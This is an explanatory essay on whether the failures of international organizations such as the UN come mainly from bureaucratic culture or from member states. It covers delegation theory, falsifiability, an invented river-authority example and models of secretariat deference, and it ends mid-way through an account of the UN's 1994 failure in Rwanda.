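# Bureaucratic culture or member states: who is to blame when international organizations fail

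## What does it mean to blame an organization's staff or its member states?

An international organization is a body that states create by agreement, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Health Organization. Its member governments make the decisions, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, serves them. Governments set up these organizations to do work they could not easily do alone, such as policing a ceasefire or coordinating the response to an epidemic, but some of that work fails badly.

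Scholars disagree about why international organizations fail. The culture explanation traces failure mainly to the staff's bureaucratic culture, meaning their rules, their routines and the shared beliefs through which they interpret events. The state explanation traces it mainly to the member governments, which choose the organization's tasks, hold vetoes and provide or withhold its funding. Someone who accepts either explanation can still find fault with the other party.

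### Two bodies under one name

People who complain that "the UN" failed may mean either of two groups. Weiss (2009) credits the political scientist Inis Claude with distinguishing the "First UN", where member states make decisions, from the "Second UN" of secretariat heads and staff. Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) calls any general statement that begins "The UN is" necessarily wrong. That is too strong if taken literally, but it is a sensible warning to anyone assigning blame.

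The United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, gives nearly all formal powers to governments rather than staff. Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which approves the budget and divides the expenses among the members. The Security Council has fifteen members: five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. The Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists, and it may then impose economic sanctions or authorize force. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them by voting against them. The Council has no army of its own, and the Charter's drafters expected member states to supply forces under agreements that each government would first have to negotiate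 and ratify.

The Secretariat has less power. Chapter XV of the Charter makes the Secretary-General the organization's "chief administrative officer", whom the General Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation. He or she attends the Council's meetings, carries out the tasks that governments entrust to the office, and hires staff under regulations that the Assembly sets. The Secretary-General has no vote but does have one political power, under Article 99, to bring to the Council's attention any matter that in his or her opinion may threaten international peace and security. Article 100 forbids the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence the staff.

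The staff can warn, advise and administer, while the governments can authorize, pay and refuse. Neither group can do the other's job. The UN Security Council cannot vote to stop a massacre it never hears about, and even a Secretary-General who learns of one within the hour cannot send troops unless governments provide them.

Governments accept this arrangement because they gain from delegating. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), define delegation as a conditional, revocable grant of authority from a principal to an agent, who then acts on the principal's behalf. In an international organization, the member states are the principals and the secretariat is the agent. No principal can write an instruction for every case, so principals often grant discretion, naming the goal and leaving the means to the agent. The chapter gives the example of a commander who orders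 a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics open. The example shows how either side might fail. The lieutenant may choose foolish tactics, or the commander may have picked a hill that nobody could take with the soldiers supplied. In the second case, studying the lieutenant's tactics will not explain much.

### The culture explanation

The culture explanation owes most to the American political scientists Barnett and Finnemore. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that bureaucracies have power because people defer to impersonal rules and because officials know things that their political masters do not. International staffs have both advantages. The World Bank, for example, had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, because it employed so many of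 the recognized experts. But the same features can undermine an organization's mission. A large staff that relies on rules to act predictably can put those rules ahead of their purpose, and specialists who know one field well may see little outside it.

Barnett and Finnemore define dysfunction as behaviour that undermines an organization's publicly stated objectives. They allow that a failure to meet those objectives may suit some of the members quite well. Pathology is a narrower term for dysfunction that can be traced to bureaucratic culture, so it includes a claim about causes. Anyone can observe that a peacekeeping mission did not keep the peace, but to call that failure a pathology, an investigator has to show that it came from the staff's rules and beliefs. A separate difficulty is whether any evidence could show that claim to be false.

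The article sorts theories of dysfunction by whether the cause lies inside or outside the organization, and whether it is material (money, posts, power) or cultural (rules, beliefs, norms).

| | Inside the organization | Outside the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Departments compete for budgets, staff and turf, and the bargains they strike harm the overall mission (theories of bureaucratic politics) | Member states disagree, or do not want the mandate fulfilled in a particular case, and deny the staff the better options (realist and neoliberal theories) |
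| Cultural | The staff's own rules, routines and beliefs lead them away from the mission (bureaucratic culture; only this cell is pathology) | The staff follow what the wider world regards as legitimate, whether or not it works, or take over that world's contradictory values (the world polity model) |

Realists and neoliberals disagree about how much states can cooperate, but both treat international organizations as instruments of states. In the world polity model, states adopt practices because they are seen as respectable. For example, many governments control arms exports through multilateral arrangements. On this view, they do so because multilateralism has prestige, without evidence that it stops arms more efficiently than other methods would.

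A person can blame the staff without accepting the culture explanation. Under the table's categories, a feud over budgets between two departments is the secretariat's own fault, but it is not a pathology because its source is material rather than cultural.

The table also shows that the claim is modest, because Barnett and Finnemore give the state explanation its own cell. They write that bureaucratic culture is one source of dysfunction among several, and that demands from states may override it. States may even create it, when governments with conflicting aims give an organization conflicting tasks. An investigator could then find a real pathology in the secretariat and trace it to a bargain among governments.

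The article describes five mechanisms in the cell for bureaucratic culture. In the "irrationality of rationalization", rules become ends in themselves, as when UN officials hold an election because elections mark an operation as a success, even where the evidence suggests that the country is not ready. "Bureaucratic universalism" means applying one general rule to unlike cases. Critics accused the IMF of this when it prescribed roughly the same austerity to Asian governments in the financial crisis of the late 1990s as it had in Latin America. "Normalization of deviance", an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, means that officials make small exceptions to a safeguard until the exceptions become routine and newcomers do not know that anyone ever thought them risky. "Insulation" means that staff hear little about their own results and share a professional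 outlook that nobody outside corrects, as critics have said of the World Bank's economists. "Cultural contestation" is a clash between parts of the organization with different outlooks. At the UN refugee agency, for example, lawyers defend each refugee's right not to return to danger, while regional bureaus may accept a risky return for the sake of a peace agreement.

Barnett and Finnemore expect every bureaucracy to show some worship of rules, some universalism and some normalized deviance. They expect these problems to be worse where the mission is vague, feedback is weak or one profession dominates, and they think these conditions also produce insulation and cultural contestation. All of these claims are probabilistic. They also say that culture can produce good conduct, so finding a strong culture in a secretariat does not by itself explain a failure. Their examples illustrate the mechanisms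 but do not test them against alternative explanations. They knew of no existing study of normalized deviance in international organizations and offered only one possible example, the refugee agency's gradual lowering of its barriers to sending refugees home.

### The state explanation

Defenders of the state explanation can blame governments even when staff are timid or rule-bound, because a secretariat does not choose its mandate, troops or budget. When governments cannot agree, or would rather the organization did little in a particular case, they rule out the better options and leave officials to choose "between the bad and the awful", as Barnett and Finnemore put it in their summary of this view. They also report that Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of cooperation among states, told them privately that international organizations often adopt their policies because they are weak and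 lack autonomy, rather than because they are strong and autonomous.

A general remark like this reverses the culture explanation. Staff who seem to an outsider to have an ingrained love of procedure may be behaving as people ordinarily do when they know they have no power to do anything else. The remark is not, however, evidence about any particular case.

A government can also defeat an organization without a veto. It can vote for an ambitious mandate and then lend no soldiers, or it can pay its contributions late. Under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach two full years' contributions, and the Assembly may still let it vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control. A researcher who looked only at the votes would find a supportive government in both cases.

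The extreme form of the state explanation treats the secretariat as a machine that governments operate. Barnett and Finnemore object that scholars who start from this assumption cannot discover that it is wrong, because they have ruled out independent action by the staff before looking. They add that they had found no detailed empirical study that supported it. Research on the World Bank, the European Union and UN peacekeeping repeatedly found staffs with their own agendas. This seems a fair objection to the extreme form, but a more careful defender could reply that staff may have plenty of freedom in routine work and very little in a crisis, when powerful governments are paying attention, and that people mostly argue about the crises afterwards.

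The two schools also disagree about what an organization's survival shows. Neoliberal theorists reason that members would abandon an organization that did not serve them, so one that survives must be useful. Barnett and Finnemore reply that organizations often defeat their own aims repeatedly without being shut down. They are right, but this does not show who is to blame, because the staff may have shielded themselves from criticism, or the governments with the power to punish them may be content with the results.

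### Staff with interests of their own

Principal-agent theory offers a third account, in which the staff do harm by pursuing what they want. Economists usually apply it to pairs such as clients and lawyers or patients and doctors. Hawkins and colleagues call an agent's independent action agency slack when the principal does not want it. Slack can be shirking, where the agent puts in as little effort as possible, or slippage, where the agent moves policy away from the principal's preferred outcome and towards its own. Principals can limit both by screening the people they appoint, monitoring their work and punishing disobedience, though every control takes resources. An agent's autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the controls are in place, and it can be small even when the agent has wide discretion. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors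 in Iraq, who could decide which sites to visit but had little autonomy because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for specific results.

On this theory, the staff and the member governments can share responsibility for a failure if the staff slacked and the governments chose controls that let them. The governments may have had a good reason, since closer supervision might have cost more than it saved.

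Barnett and Finnemore had doubts about applying the theory to international organizations. To use it, an analyst must specify in advance what the staff want, which is hard to do when the principals created the organization and wrote its mission. Many officials of NATO, the Western military alliance, and of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations in the 1990s, contrary to the usual assumption that bureaucrats want bigger budgets and more turf. Hawkins and colleagues, writing later, deliberately assume no particular preferences, so the framework fits altruists as well as wealth-seekers. This answers the objection, but the framework cannot predict what the staff will do with their freedom until someone specifies their preferences. One plausible way to do that is to study the staff's culture.

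International organizations also have many principals, which complicates blame. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, give the example of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011. The US government regarded the admission as slippage by the secretariat and withheld its contributions. But member states, not the secretariat, had voted to admit Palestine, with support from Russia and the African and Arab states. To those governments, the secretariat was doing its job. "Slack" therefore makes sense only when the principals agree on what they wanted, or when the analyst states whose wishes are the standard.

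### Cause, moral blame and legal liability

Both explanations are claims about causes, and people slide easily from causes to guilt. An invented example may help to keep them apart.

Several governments run a river authority. Its engineers report that the flood gauge at one dam is failing and ask for a new one. Most of the governments read the report and refuse to pay, but one votes in favour. Months later, the river rises at night and the gauge stops sending readings. The manual requires staff to treat a missing reading as normal, so the duty officer sounds no alarm. At the dam, a crew on loan from the government that voted in favour opens the gates to relieve the pressure. The crew is following an order from its own ministry, which reasonably assumes that the alarm has gone out and the village below is empty. People are still in the village, and some of them drown.

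The officer was part of the cause, because an alarm would have saved the villagers, but few people would blame someone who did exactly what the manual required. Moral blame falls more heavily on the governments that knew of the danger and could have removed it cheaply, and some falls on whoever wrote the manual. Legal liability may fall on a different party. Ryngaert (2012) finds in *Apportioning Responsibility between the UN and Member States in UN Peace-Support Operations* that courts tend to divide responsibility for wrongful acts by asking who had "effective control". A court that applied this standard to the opening of the gates could well hold the lending state liable, even though that state was the only one that had voted to replace the gauge.

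Moral blame is especially difficult to apply to an organization. Erskine, in *Blood on the UN's hands*, points out that people who condemn the UN for failing to act assume that it has duties and can deliberate and act on them. She thinks one should treat the UN as such a body only with great care and some qualification. The veto is one reason for caution, since it is odd to say that "the UN" chose to stand by when one permanent member blocked a rescue that the other fourteen members of the Security Council supported. Blaming individuals instead does not always help. *Excesses of Responsibility*, an article about atrocity trials, argues that prosecuting individuals leaves part of the responsibility for collective crimes unassigned.

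Causal responsibility raises a different problem, because it can't be divided into shares. A new gauge would have prevented the deaths, and so would an officer who ignored the manual or a crew that checked the village first. Each party can truthfully say that the disaster also required someone else's mistake. Saying that a failure came "mainly" from the staff or the governments therefore requires a further standard, such as which party departed furthest from what its role required, or which mistake would have led to another disaster if this one had not happened.

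Blame also depends on small facts about who asked for what. Suppose the engineers had never requested the new gauge, because they expected the governments to refuse. The flood and the deaths would be the same, but the governments could say that nobody told them, the engineers could say that asking was pointless, and there would be no vote to show who was right.

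## Can a claim that bureaucratic culture caused a failure be tested?

The engineers in the river example could have had either of two reasons for never asking for a new gauge. Their manual may have taught them that a silent gauge was nothing to worry about, or they may have known that it was dangerous but also that the governments would refuse to pay. The first reason supports the culture explanation and the second supports the state explanation, but an investigator sees the same missing request either way. A critic of the culture explanation can also object that its defenders have stated it so loosely that no finding could count against it.

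### The falsifiability objection

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Barnett and Finnemore's 1999 article defines a pathology as a failure caused by an organization's culture. If an organization fails because its members do not pay their contributions, that failure is not a pathology under this definition, so a critic cannot use it as a counterexample to the theory. The statement that pathologies come from culture is therefore true by definition and cannot be falsified.

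Barnett and Finnemore also write that their approach does not allow claims of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow", though it can explain how certain kinds of bureaucratic behaviour are possible or even probable. So a secretariat that follows its rulebook slavishly and still does its job well does not contradict them. They do not put a number on "probable", or say how much worse a vague mission, weak feedback or a dominant profession makes matters, or how an outsider could measure the vagueness of a mission. If an organization with all three conditions performs well, a defender can reply that they claimed only a tendency.

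Their list of mechanisms is so broad that an investigator could fit one to almost any disaster, since the files will show either a rule that the staff followed or one that they bent. Clinging to a rule fits the irrationality of rationalization, and relaxing one fits the normalization of deviance. The UN refugee agency's lowered barriers to return may count as normalized deviance, but if it had refused every risky return, critics could have said that its lawyers put procedure ahead of peace.

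The relation between culture and governments is just as flexible, since demands from states may either override an organization's culture or create it. If officials obey a powerful government, a defender of the cultural explanation can say that the government overrode their culture, and if they resist, that their culture prevailed. If their bad habits turn out to come from contradictory instructions that governments gave them years earlier, the defender can still call the habits a culture and the failure a pathology.

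No single failure could refute the general claim that bureaucracies are prone to defeat their own purposes. A comparison of many organizations might refute it, if those with vague missions, weak feedback and one dominant profession defeated their own aims no more often than the rest. Similarly, one healthy old smoker does not refute the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, but equal rates of cancer among smokers and non-smokers would. Such a comparison would not by itself show what caused a particular failure, which is usually what people arguing about that failure want to know.

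### How far the reply goes

Barnett and Finnemore anticipate part of the objection. They call their explanation constitutive, which means that it describes how a thing's makeup gives it its properties. They compare it to the discovery of the structure of DNA. The description of the double helix made causal arguments about genetics and disease possible, although it was not itself a causal claim about any illness. They argue that researchers who understand what a bureaucracy consists of can likewise form hypotheses about what it will do.

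This is a good defence of studying bureaucracies closely, but it does not help much in assigning blame. A doctor who knows the structure of DNA still has to find out whether a particular patient's illness is inherited. Similarly, the claim that a secretariat's culture caused a particular failure needs its own evidence.

Their other, more useful reply is that only "intensive empirical study" can show which causes produce which effects. They ask researchers to trace where an organization's policies came from, how staff carried them out, where practice departed from policy, and what followed. In one of their examples, the anthropologist James Ferguson compared the World Bank's description of Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, with what historians, geographers and demographers knew about it. The Bank's description bore little resemblance to theirs, but the problems it identified were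 precisely those the Bank knew how to solve. It is hard to see why any member government would have needed that particular mistake, so the finding favours the culture explanation. It does not settle the matter, because governments that wanted the Bank to keep lending may have been content with any description that justified a loan.

Research like Ferguson's can test a claim about one failure even where the general theory can't be tested. But the article never specifies which findings should lead a researcher to blame the governments instead, and a researcher who hasn't decided this beforehand can end up searching for confirming details. The objection seems right about the framework as Barnett and Finnemore wrote it, but it is much weaker against a researcher who first states which findings would change his or her mind.

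### The unspoken veto

Defenders of the state explanation can protect it from contrary evidence just as easily. If governments vote an option down, they can say the governments caused the failure. If governments approve it and the staff then fail, they can say the governments supplied too little money or too few troops. If the staff never propose it, they can say the staff knew some powerful government would veto it. If the staff defy a powerful government without consequences, they can say that government didn't care much about the issue. Any of these claims may be true in a particular case, but someone who can choose among them after the event can explain every outcome.

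The unspoken veto is the hardest of these to check, because it involves no vote and perhaps no conversation. An investigator can still test it by checking four conditions. Some government must have objected to the option at the time. The staff must have known of the objection, or at least believed there was one. They must also have thought of the option, and dropped it only because of the objection. If the record contradicts any of these conditions, the unspoken veto did not keep the staff quiet.

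If staff did not ask governments for something because they correctly expected a refusal, that points towards the governments as the cause. If the governments would have agreed but nobody in the secretariat checked, the cause was a mistaken belief that officials shared. That points towards the staff, because shared beliefs are by definition part of bureaucratic culture.

### A secretariat that guesses what a powerful state wants

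When staff do not propose an option because they expect powerful governments to refuse it, political scientists call this an anticipated reaction. It is the main reason why it is so hard to tell whether bureaucratic culture or member states caused a failure. Staff who are timid by habit and staff who correctly expect a powerful government to refuse will both stay silent. This is a case of observational equivalence, in which two explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot show which one is correct.

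A formal model shows how this can happen even in a secretariat with no culture. *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, a working paper by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, political scientists at Texas A&M University and New York University, models an organization that funds development projects, much as the World Bank does. It has a secretariat, one dominant member state (the "hegemon") and many smaller members. The smaller members care only about a project's developmental value, and the hegemon cares only about its political value. The secretariat cares about neither and just wants the members to fund as many of its projects as possible.

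In the game, the hegemon first declares whether it will vote for a proposed project. The secretariat then studies the project and estimates its developmental value, with more expert staff producing more accurate estimates. Next, it decides whether to recommend the project. If it does, it gives the members its honest estimate, and each member weighs this against its own information and votes yes if the expected value exceeds its share of the cost. The project goes ahead if it wins at least half of the weighted votes.

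For the secretariat, a funded project brings a benefit *ψ*. Preparing a recommendation costs *c* whatever happens, and a recommendation that the members reject costs a further *ρ* in lost reputation. If *p* is the probability that the members will fund the project, the secretariat gains from recommending it when *pψ* − (1 − *p*)*ρ* − *c* is at least zero, which is the same as

*p* ≥ (*c* + *ρ*) / (*ψ* + *ρ*).

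For instance, if the benefit is 4, the preparation cost is 1 and the reputational cost is 2, the secretariat needs at least a 50% chance of success.

The hegemon's votes change that chance. If the hegemon holds a share *α* of all the votes and supports the project, the secretariat needs a fraction (1 − 2*α*)/(2 − 2*α*) of the other members' votes. If the hegemon opposes the project, the secretariat needs 1/(2 − 2*α*) of them. The United States accepted a limit of about 30% of the votes when the IMF began, and it now holds about 16%. At 30%, a loan would need 29% of the remaining votes with American support and 71% without it. At 16%, it would need 40% and 60%.

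The secretariat therefore sets a lower standard for projects that the hegemon likes. Malis and colleagues call this "shading" its recommendations. On average, the funded projects that the hegemon supports are worse for development than those it opposes, although nobody in the model wants bad projects or lies about them. The staff are only taking account of how members will vote, but an outsider who read the files might well conclude that they had absorbed the hegemon's view of the world.

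Shading declines as the staff become more expert. Members trust accurate estimates more, so the secretariat can win enough votes by finding good projects and needs the hegemon's support less. With perfect information, it would apply the same standard to every project. Shading increases with the hegemon's power, and Malis and colleagues say that if the hegemon had a veto, the secretariat would fully adjust its recommendations to the hegemon's wishes. The model describes lending rather than responses to massacres, but it gives some reason to expect more anticipated reaction around the UN Security Council, where five members hold vetoes, than in a development bank.

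*The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith 2026), the revised version of the paper, makes the evidence even harder to find. It drops the hegemon's declaration and assumes that everyone already knows the project's political value to the hegemon. The secretariat still shades its recommendations, but the two exchange no message that a historian could later discover.

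Voting records are not much help either. The revised paper cites a State Department report of April 1978 on more than 500 loans that had come to a vote in international financial institutions since January 1977. The United States had voted against 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 were approved. Malis and colleagues use this to show that the United States cannot block ordinary loans. If their model is right, though, the record is not proof of American weakness. A secretariat that shades its recommendations sends the board a project the hegemon dislikes only when the project will probably pass anyway. The hegemon should then lose most of the votes in which it opposes a project, because its opposition has already kept the projects less likely to pass from reaching the board.

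Many organizations rarely vote. The World Bank's executive board usually decides by consensus, which the chair declares after informally tallying the weight behind each side. What governments say in meetings can be more informative. Malis and colleagues describe a study by Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis of comments by IMF board members in 3,111 discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. The most powerful members' comments correlated with their trade and aid interests.

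The model by Malis and colleagues shows that deference to a powerful state is weak evidence of a deferential culture, because staff with no beliefs about development would defer too. It does not prove that any real secretariat slants its recommendations to suit such a state. To make the mechanism easy to see, Malis and colleagues assume that staff have no interest in development, and they say they do not think this is strictly accurate.

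### Where the two explanations part

An investigator needs evidence from inside the process to separate the two explanations. Process tracing tests explanations of a single case against the detailed record of who knew, proposed and decided what, and when. For each matter below, the state explanation covers both open refusal by states and officials acting on the reaction they expected from states.

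| | If the staff's culture was the main cause | If the member governments were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Options proposed | Staff never think of the missing option, or reject it as improper or against the rules | Staff propose it and governments refuse, or staff work it out and drop it because they expect a refusal |
| Information withheld | Routine filters out the same kinds of fact whichever government would have welcomed them | Staff hold back what a powerful government does not want to hear, or governments ignore what staff tell them |
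| Timing | The habit is older than any government's objection in this case | Staff fall silent after a government signals its view, or after similar refusals |
| A change in what governments want | Staff carry on as before, at least for a time | Staff change course soon, without new rules or new training |

Some of these findings count for more than others. In a hoop test, the investigator looks for something that must be there if the explanation is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the explanation, but passing shows only that it remains possible. One such test of the claim that an old habit kept the staff quiet is whether the habit began before the decision. The claim of an unspoken veto can be tested in the same way, by checking whether any government had the objection.

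In a smoking-gun test, the investigator looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. If an official had written in the margin of a finished proposal that one of the permanent members would never accept it, that would strongly support the state explanation. A memo in which officials refuse to use a power that governments have just urged them to use would do the same for the culture explanation. Failure to find such a document proves little, because most officials do not write these things down.

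The shading model also predicts that a secretariat will distort only its choice of which projects to recommend, never its reports on the projects it recommends. If an investigator finds that staff regularly left important facts out of the proposals they sent forward, vote-counting of the kind Malis and colleagues describe cannot be the reason.

The model also predicts that better-informed staff will defer less to the hegemon, which runs roughly contrary to the culture explanation. Barnett and Finnemore expect a secretariat staffed heavily from one profession to be more insular and more likely to ignore what it needs to know. The two claims are compatible, since staff can be independent of Washington and still overlook conditions in Lesotho. But a researcher testing them would look for different things when an organization hires a new group of specialists.

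A change in what governments want should be the best test, because it removes the supposed obstacle while leaving the staff in place, but the results are often ambiguous. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, argues that officials adapt selectively to new problems to win resources, attention and recognition from the most important member state, and that they do so by changing the staff's expertise and tasks. Recruitment takes time, so a secretariat that responds slowly to a powerful government's new policy may be stuck in its habits, or it may just be waiting for new staff.

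Officials may also drop an option because they expect a particular government to block it, then train successors who never consider it. If that government later changes its mind and the successors still don't propose the option, the test correctly identifies culture as the cause, even though the culture began with an expected veto.

Governments can also shape a staff more directly. In *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) argue that populist leaders undermine international organizations through appointments, because they prefer political appointees to experts. If an organization staffed this way later mishandled a crisis, an investigator who started with the week of the crisis would blame the secretariat, while one who started with the appointments would blame the governments, and both could have their facts right. Barnett and Finnemore acknowledge a similar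 problem. They separate an organization from its surroundings to keep their analysis clear, but write that many theorists of culture would not accept that it can be understood this way. Anyone who says that a failure came "mainly" from one side should therefore say when their account begins.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

The engineers who never asked for a new gauge can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose an investigator initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The investigator then searches the authority's files and finds that nobody ever worked out what a new gauge would cost. This would be expected if the engineers saw nothing wrong with a silent gauge, so the investigator gives it a probability of 0.6 under that explanation. If they knew of the danger and expected a refusal, somebody would probably have checked the price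 first, so the probability is only 0.2. Multiplying the initial odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the culture explanation, or a probability of 75%.

The missing request, by contrast, was certain under both explanations, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The two explanations are observationally equivalent on this point, however shocking the missing request may seem to the public.

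| What the investigator looks for | Probability if culture was the cause | Probability if governments were the cause | Odds (culture to governments) if found | Odds if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for a new gauge | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | cannot arise |
| No estimate of the price | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| A manual, older than the fault, that calls a silent gauge normal (hoop test for culture) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
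| A note saying "the ministries will refuse, so we will not ask" (smoking gun for governments) | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 to 30 | 1.4 to 1 |

Each row starts again from even odds. The last column matters most for the falsifiability objection. Anyone who counts the lack of a price estimate as support for the culture explanation has to accept that an estimate would have counted against it; otherwise they have not offered a test. The probability of an estimate was 0.4 under the culture explanation and 0.8 under the governments explanation, so finding one would have moved the odds to 1 to 2, in favour of the governments.

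The result is only as reliable as the probabilities, and in a real case these are judgements that two reasonable people may make differently. Writing the probabilities down at least shows where they disagree. An investigator who finds a second piece of evidence may multiply again only if it is independent of the first. Two memos by the same pessimistic engineer would not be independent. The calculation also requires that exactly one of the two explanations be true. If the engineers thought the silent gauge fairly harmless and also expected a refusal, the investigator needs a third hypothesis that combines both.

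The same reasoning applies to what people say afterwards. Once the village has flooded, the engineers have a reason to say that it was pointless to ask, whether or not that is true. They are about equally likely to say it under either explanation, so it should hardly change the odds. A statement that harms the speaker deserves more weight, such as an engineer's admission that the danger never occurred to anyone.

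Official reviews are not always better. Barnett and Finnemore report that Jarat Chopra, a writer on peacekeeping, complained about the conferences meant to draw lessons from the UN's operation in Somalia. He said the organizers arranged them so that nothing damaging to the UN's record could emerge. Cables, drafts and minutes written before the outcome was known are much more valuable, particularly when they contain an option somebody considered and dropped.

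## Who was responsible for the United Nations' failure in Rwanda?

In about 100 days between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organized the murder of around 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN had a peacekeeping force in the country when the killing began, and two weeks later the Security Council cut it to about a tenth of its size.

The failure in Rwanda left one of the best records for testing whether bureaucratic culture or member states were to blame. In 1999 the United Nations promised an independent inquiry, led by former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, unrestricted access to its files. In June 2014 forty people, including former ambassadors, UN officials and peacekeepers, met in The Hague to question one another with declassified cables in front of them. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide*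 (2014) summarizes the meeting, and the museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April – July 1994* is a transcript of one session.

Rwanda's Hutu-led government had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army formed mainly by Tutsi exiles, since 1990 when the two sides signed a peace agreement at Arusha, Tanzania, in August 1993. The UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR) had a mandate under Chapter VI of the UN Charter to monitor the agreement with both sides' consent. Chapter VII would have allowed the Security Council to authorize force without that consent. Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, commanded the troops. He dealt with the peacekeeping department in New York, which Kofi Annan headed with Iqbal Riza as his deputy. Both served under the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali.

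| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October 1993 | The Council creates UNAMIR in Resolution 872 |
| 11 January 1994 | Dallaire reports a possible plan to exterminate Tutsi and says he will raid an arms cache; headquarters forbids the raid |
| 6–7 April | Unknown attackers shoot down the president's plane; the killing starts within hours, and Rwandan soldiers murder ten Belgian peacekeepers |
| 12 April | Belgium tells Boutros-Ghali that it is withdrawing its troops and wants the whole mission suspended |
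| 14 April | The Secretariat gives the Council two options, neither of which adds troops |
| 21 April | The Council votes unanimously in Resolution 912 to cut UNAMIR to about 270 |
| 29 April | Boutros-Ghali asks the Council to reconsider; estimates of the dead have reached 200,000 |
| 17 May | The Council enlarges the force in Resolution 918, with a ceiling of 5,500 |
| 25 July | UNAMIR has 550 troops |

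### The case against the Secretariat

Michael Barnett, who helped develop the culture explanation, worked at the US mission to the UN during the genocide. In *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), he argues that UN officials had learned to judge every crisis by the rules of peacekeeping. Those rules required troops to have the consent of the parties, take no side and fire only to defend themselves. The rules suit a civil war in which both armies are ready to stop fighting, and officials saw Rwanda as such a war. When the massacres began, officials interpreted them as the collapse of a ceasefire and tried to restore it.

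Fear for the organization also made UN staff reluctant to intervene in Rwanda. American and Pakistani peacekeepers had died in Somalia in 1993, after the operation moved from keeping a peace to fighting, and UN staff concluded that another such disaster could end peacekeeping. Barnett argues that officials who believed this could think staying out of Rwanda was right as well as safe. They therefore did not recommend intervention to the Security Council, which depended on them for advice.

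### The case against the governments

The case for blaming member states starts with the United States. Eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia on 3 and 4 October 1993, and the Security Council voted on Rwanda the next day. The Clinton administration then wrote strict conditions for supporting any UN operation. It issued them formally in May 1994, but John Shattuck, then an assistant secretary of state, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's conference that they had governed policy for months by then. Prudence Bushnell, who handled Rwanda day to day at the State Department, said that the US side had used every excuse to keep the mandate short and the force small, and that the Belgian withdrawal gave them the excuse they needed "to pull the plug". She had little reason to invent an account that reflects so badly on her own government.

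Belgium supplied UNAMIR's best-equipped soldiers, 440 out of roughly 2,500. In February its foreign minister, Willy Claes, asked the UN to strengthen the mission's mandate. After ten of the Belgian soldiers were murdered, Belgium withdrew the rest and Claes campaigned for the entire mission to leave. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, recalled that when Claes could not reach the Czech foreign minister or any deputy, he made his case to an official two levels below his own rank.

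France had armed and supported the Rwandan government. President Macron appointed a commission of historians, led by Vincent Duclert, to examine the French archives. In March 2021 it reported that France bore "heavy and overwhelming" responsibilities. It found that French leaders had stayed blind while a racist regime prepared a genocide, but it found no proof that they were complicit in the sense of being willing to join in the killing. The findings mostly concern French policy in Rwanda, so they are less useful for explaining why the UN failed, but they help show what a permanent member of the Security Council could have known. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's summary, French diplomats had warned in October 1990 that the RPF's invasion might end in the "physical elimination" of 500,000 to 700,000 Tutsi.

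The United Nations was also short of soldiers in general. After Resolution 918, the Secretariat approached one government after another, and a few African states offered troops if somebody else would equip and pay for them.

### The warning of 11 January

Dallaire (1994), in *Request for Protection of Informant*, told headquarters that a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia, had come forward. The man said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes, and that the militia also planned to provoke Belgian soldiers and kill some of them so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent. The informant offered to show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire said he would act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on how to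 protect the informant, though he admitted that the story might be a trap. He had some reason for doubt, as the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has since published evidence that the informant worked on both sides of Rwanda's political and ethnic divisions.

Headquarters replied that a raid went beyond the mandate and warned against "a course of action that might lead to the use of force". It told Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the mission's civilian head, to take the information to President Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia. After they did, Booh-Booh reported that the party's chairman had apparently ordered his people to hand out weapons faster.

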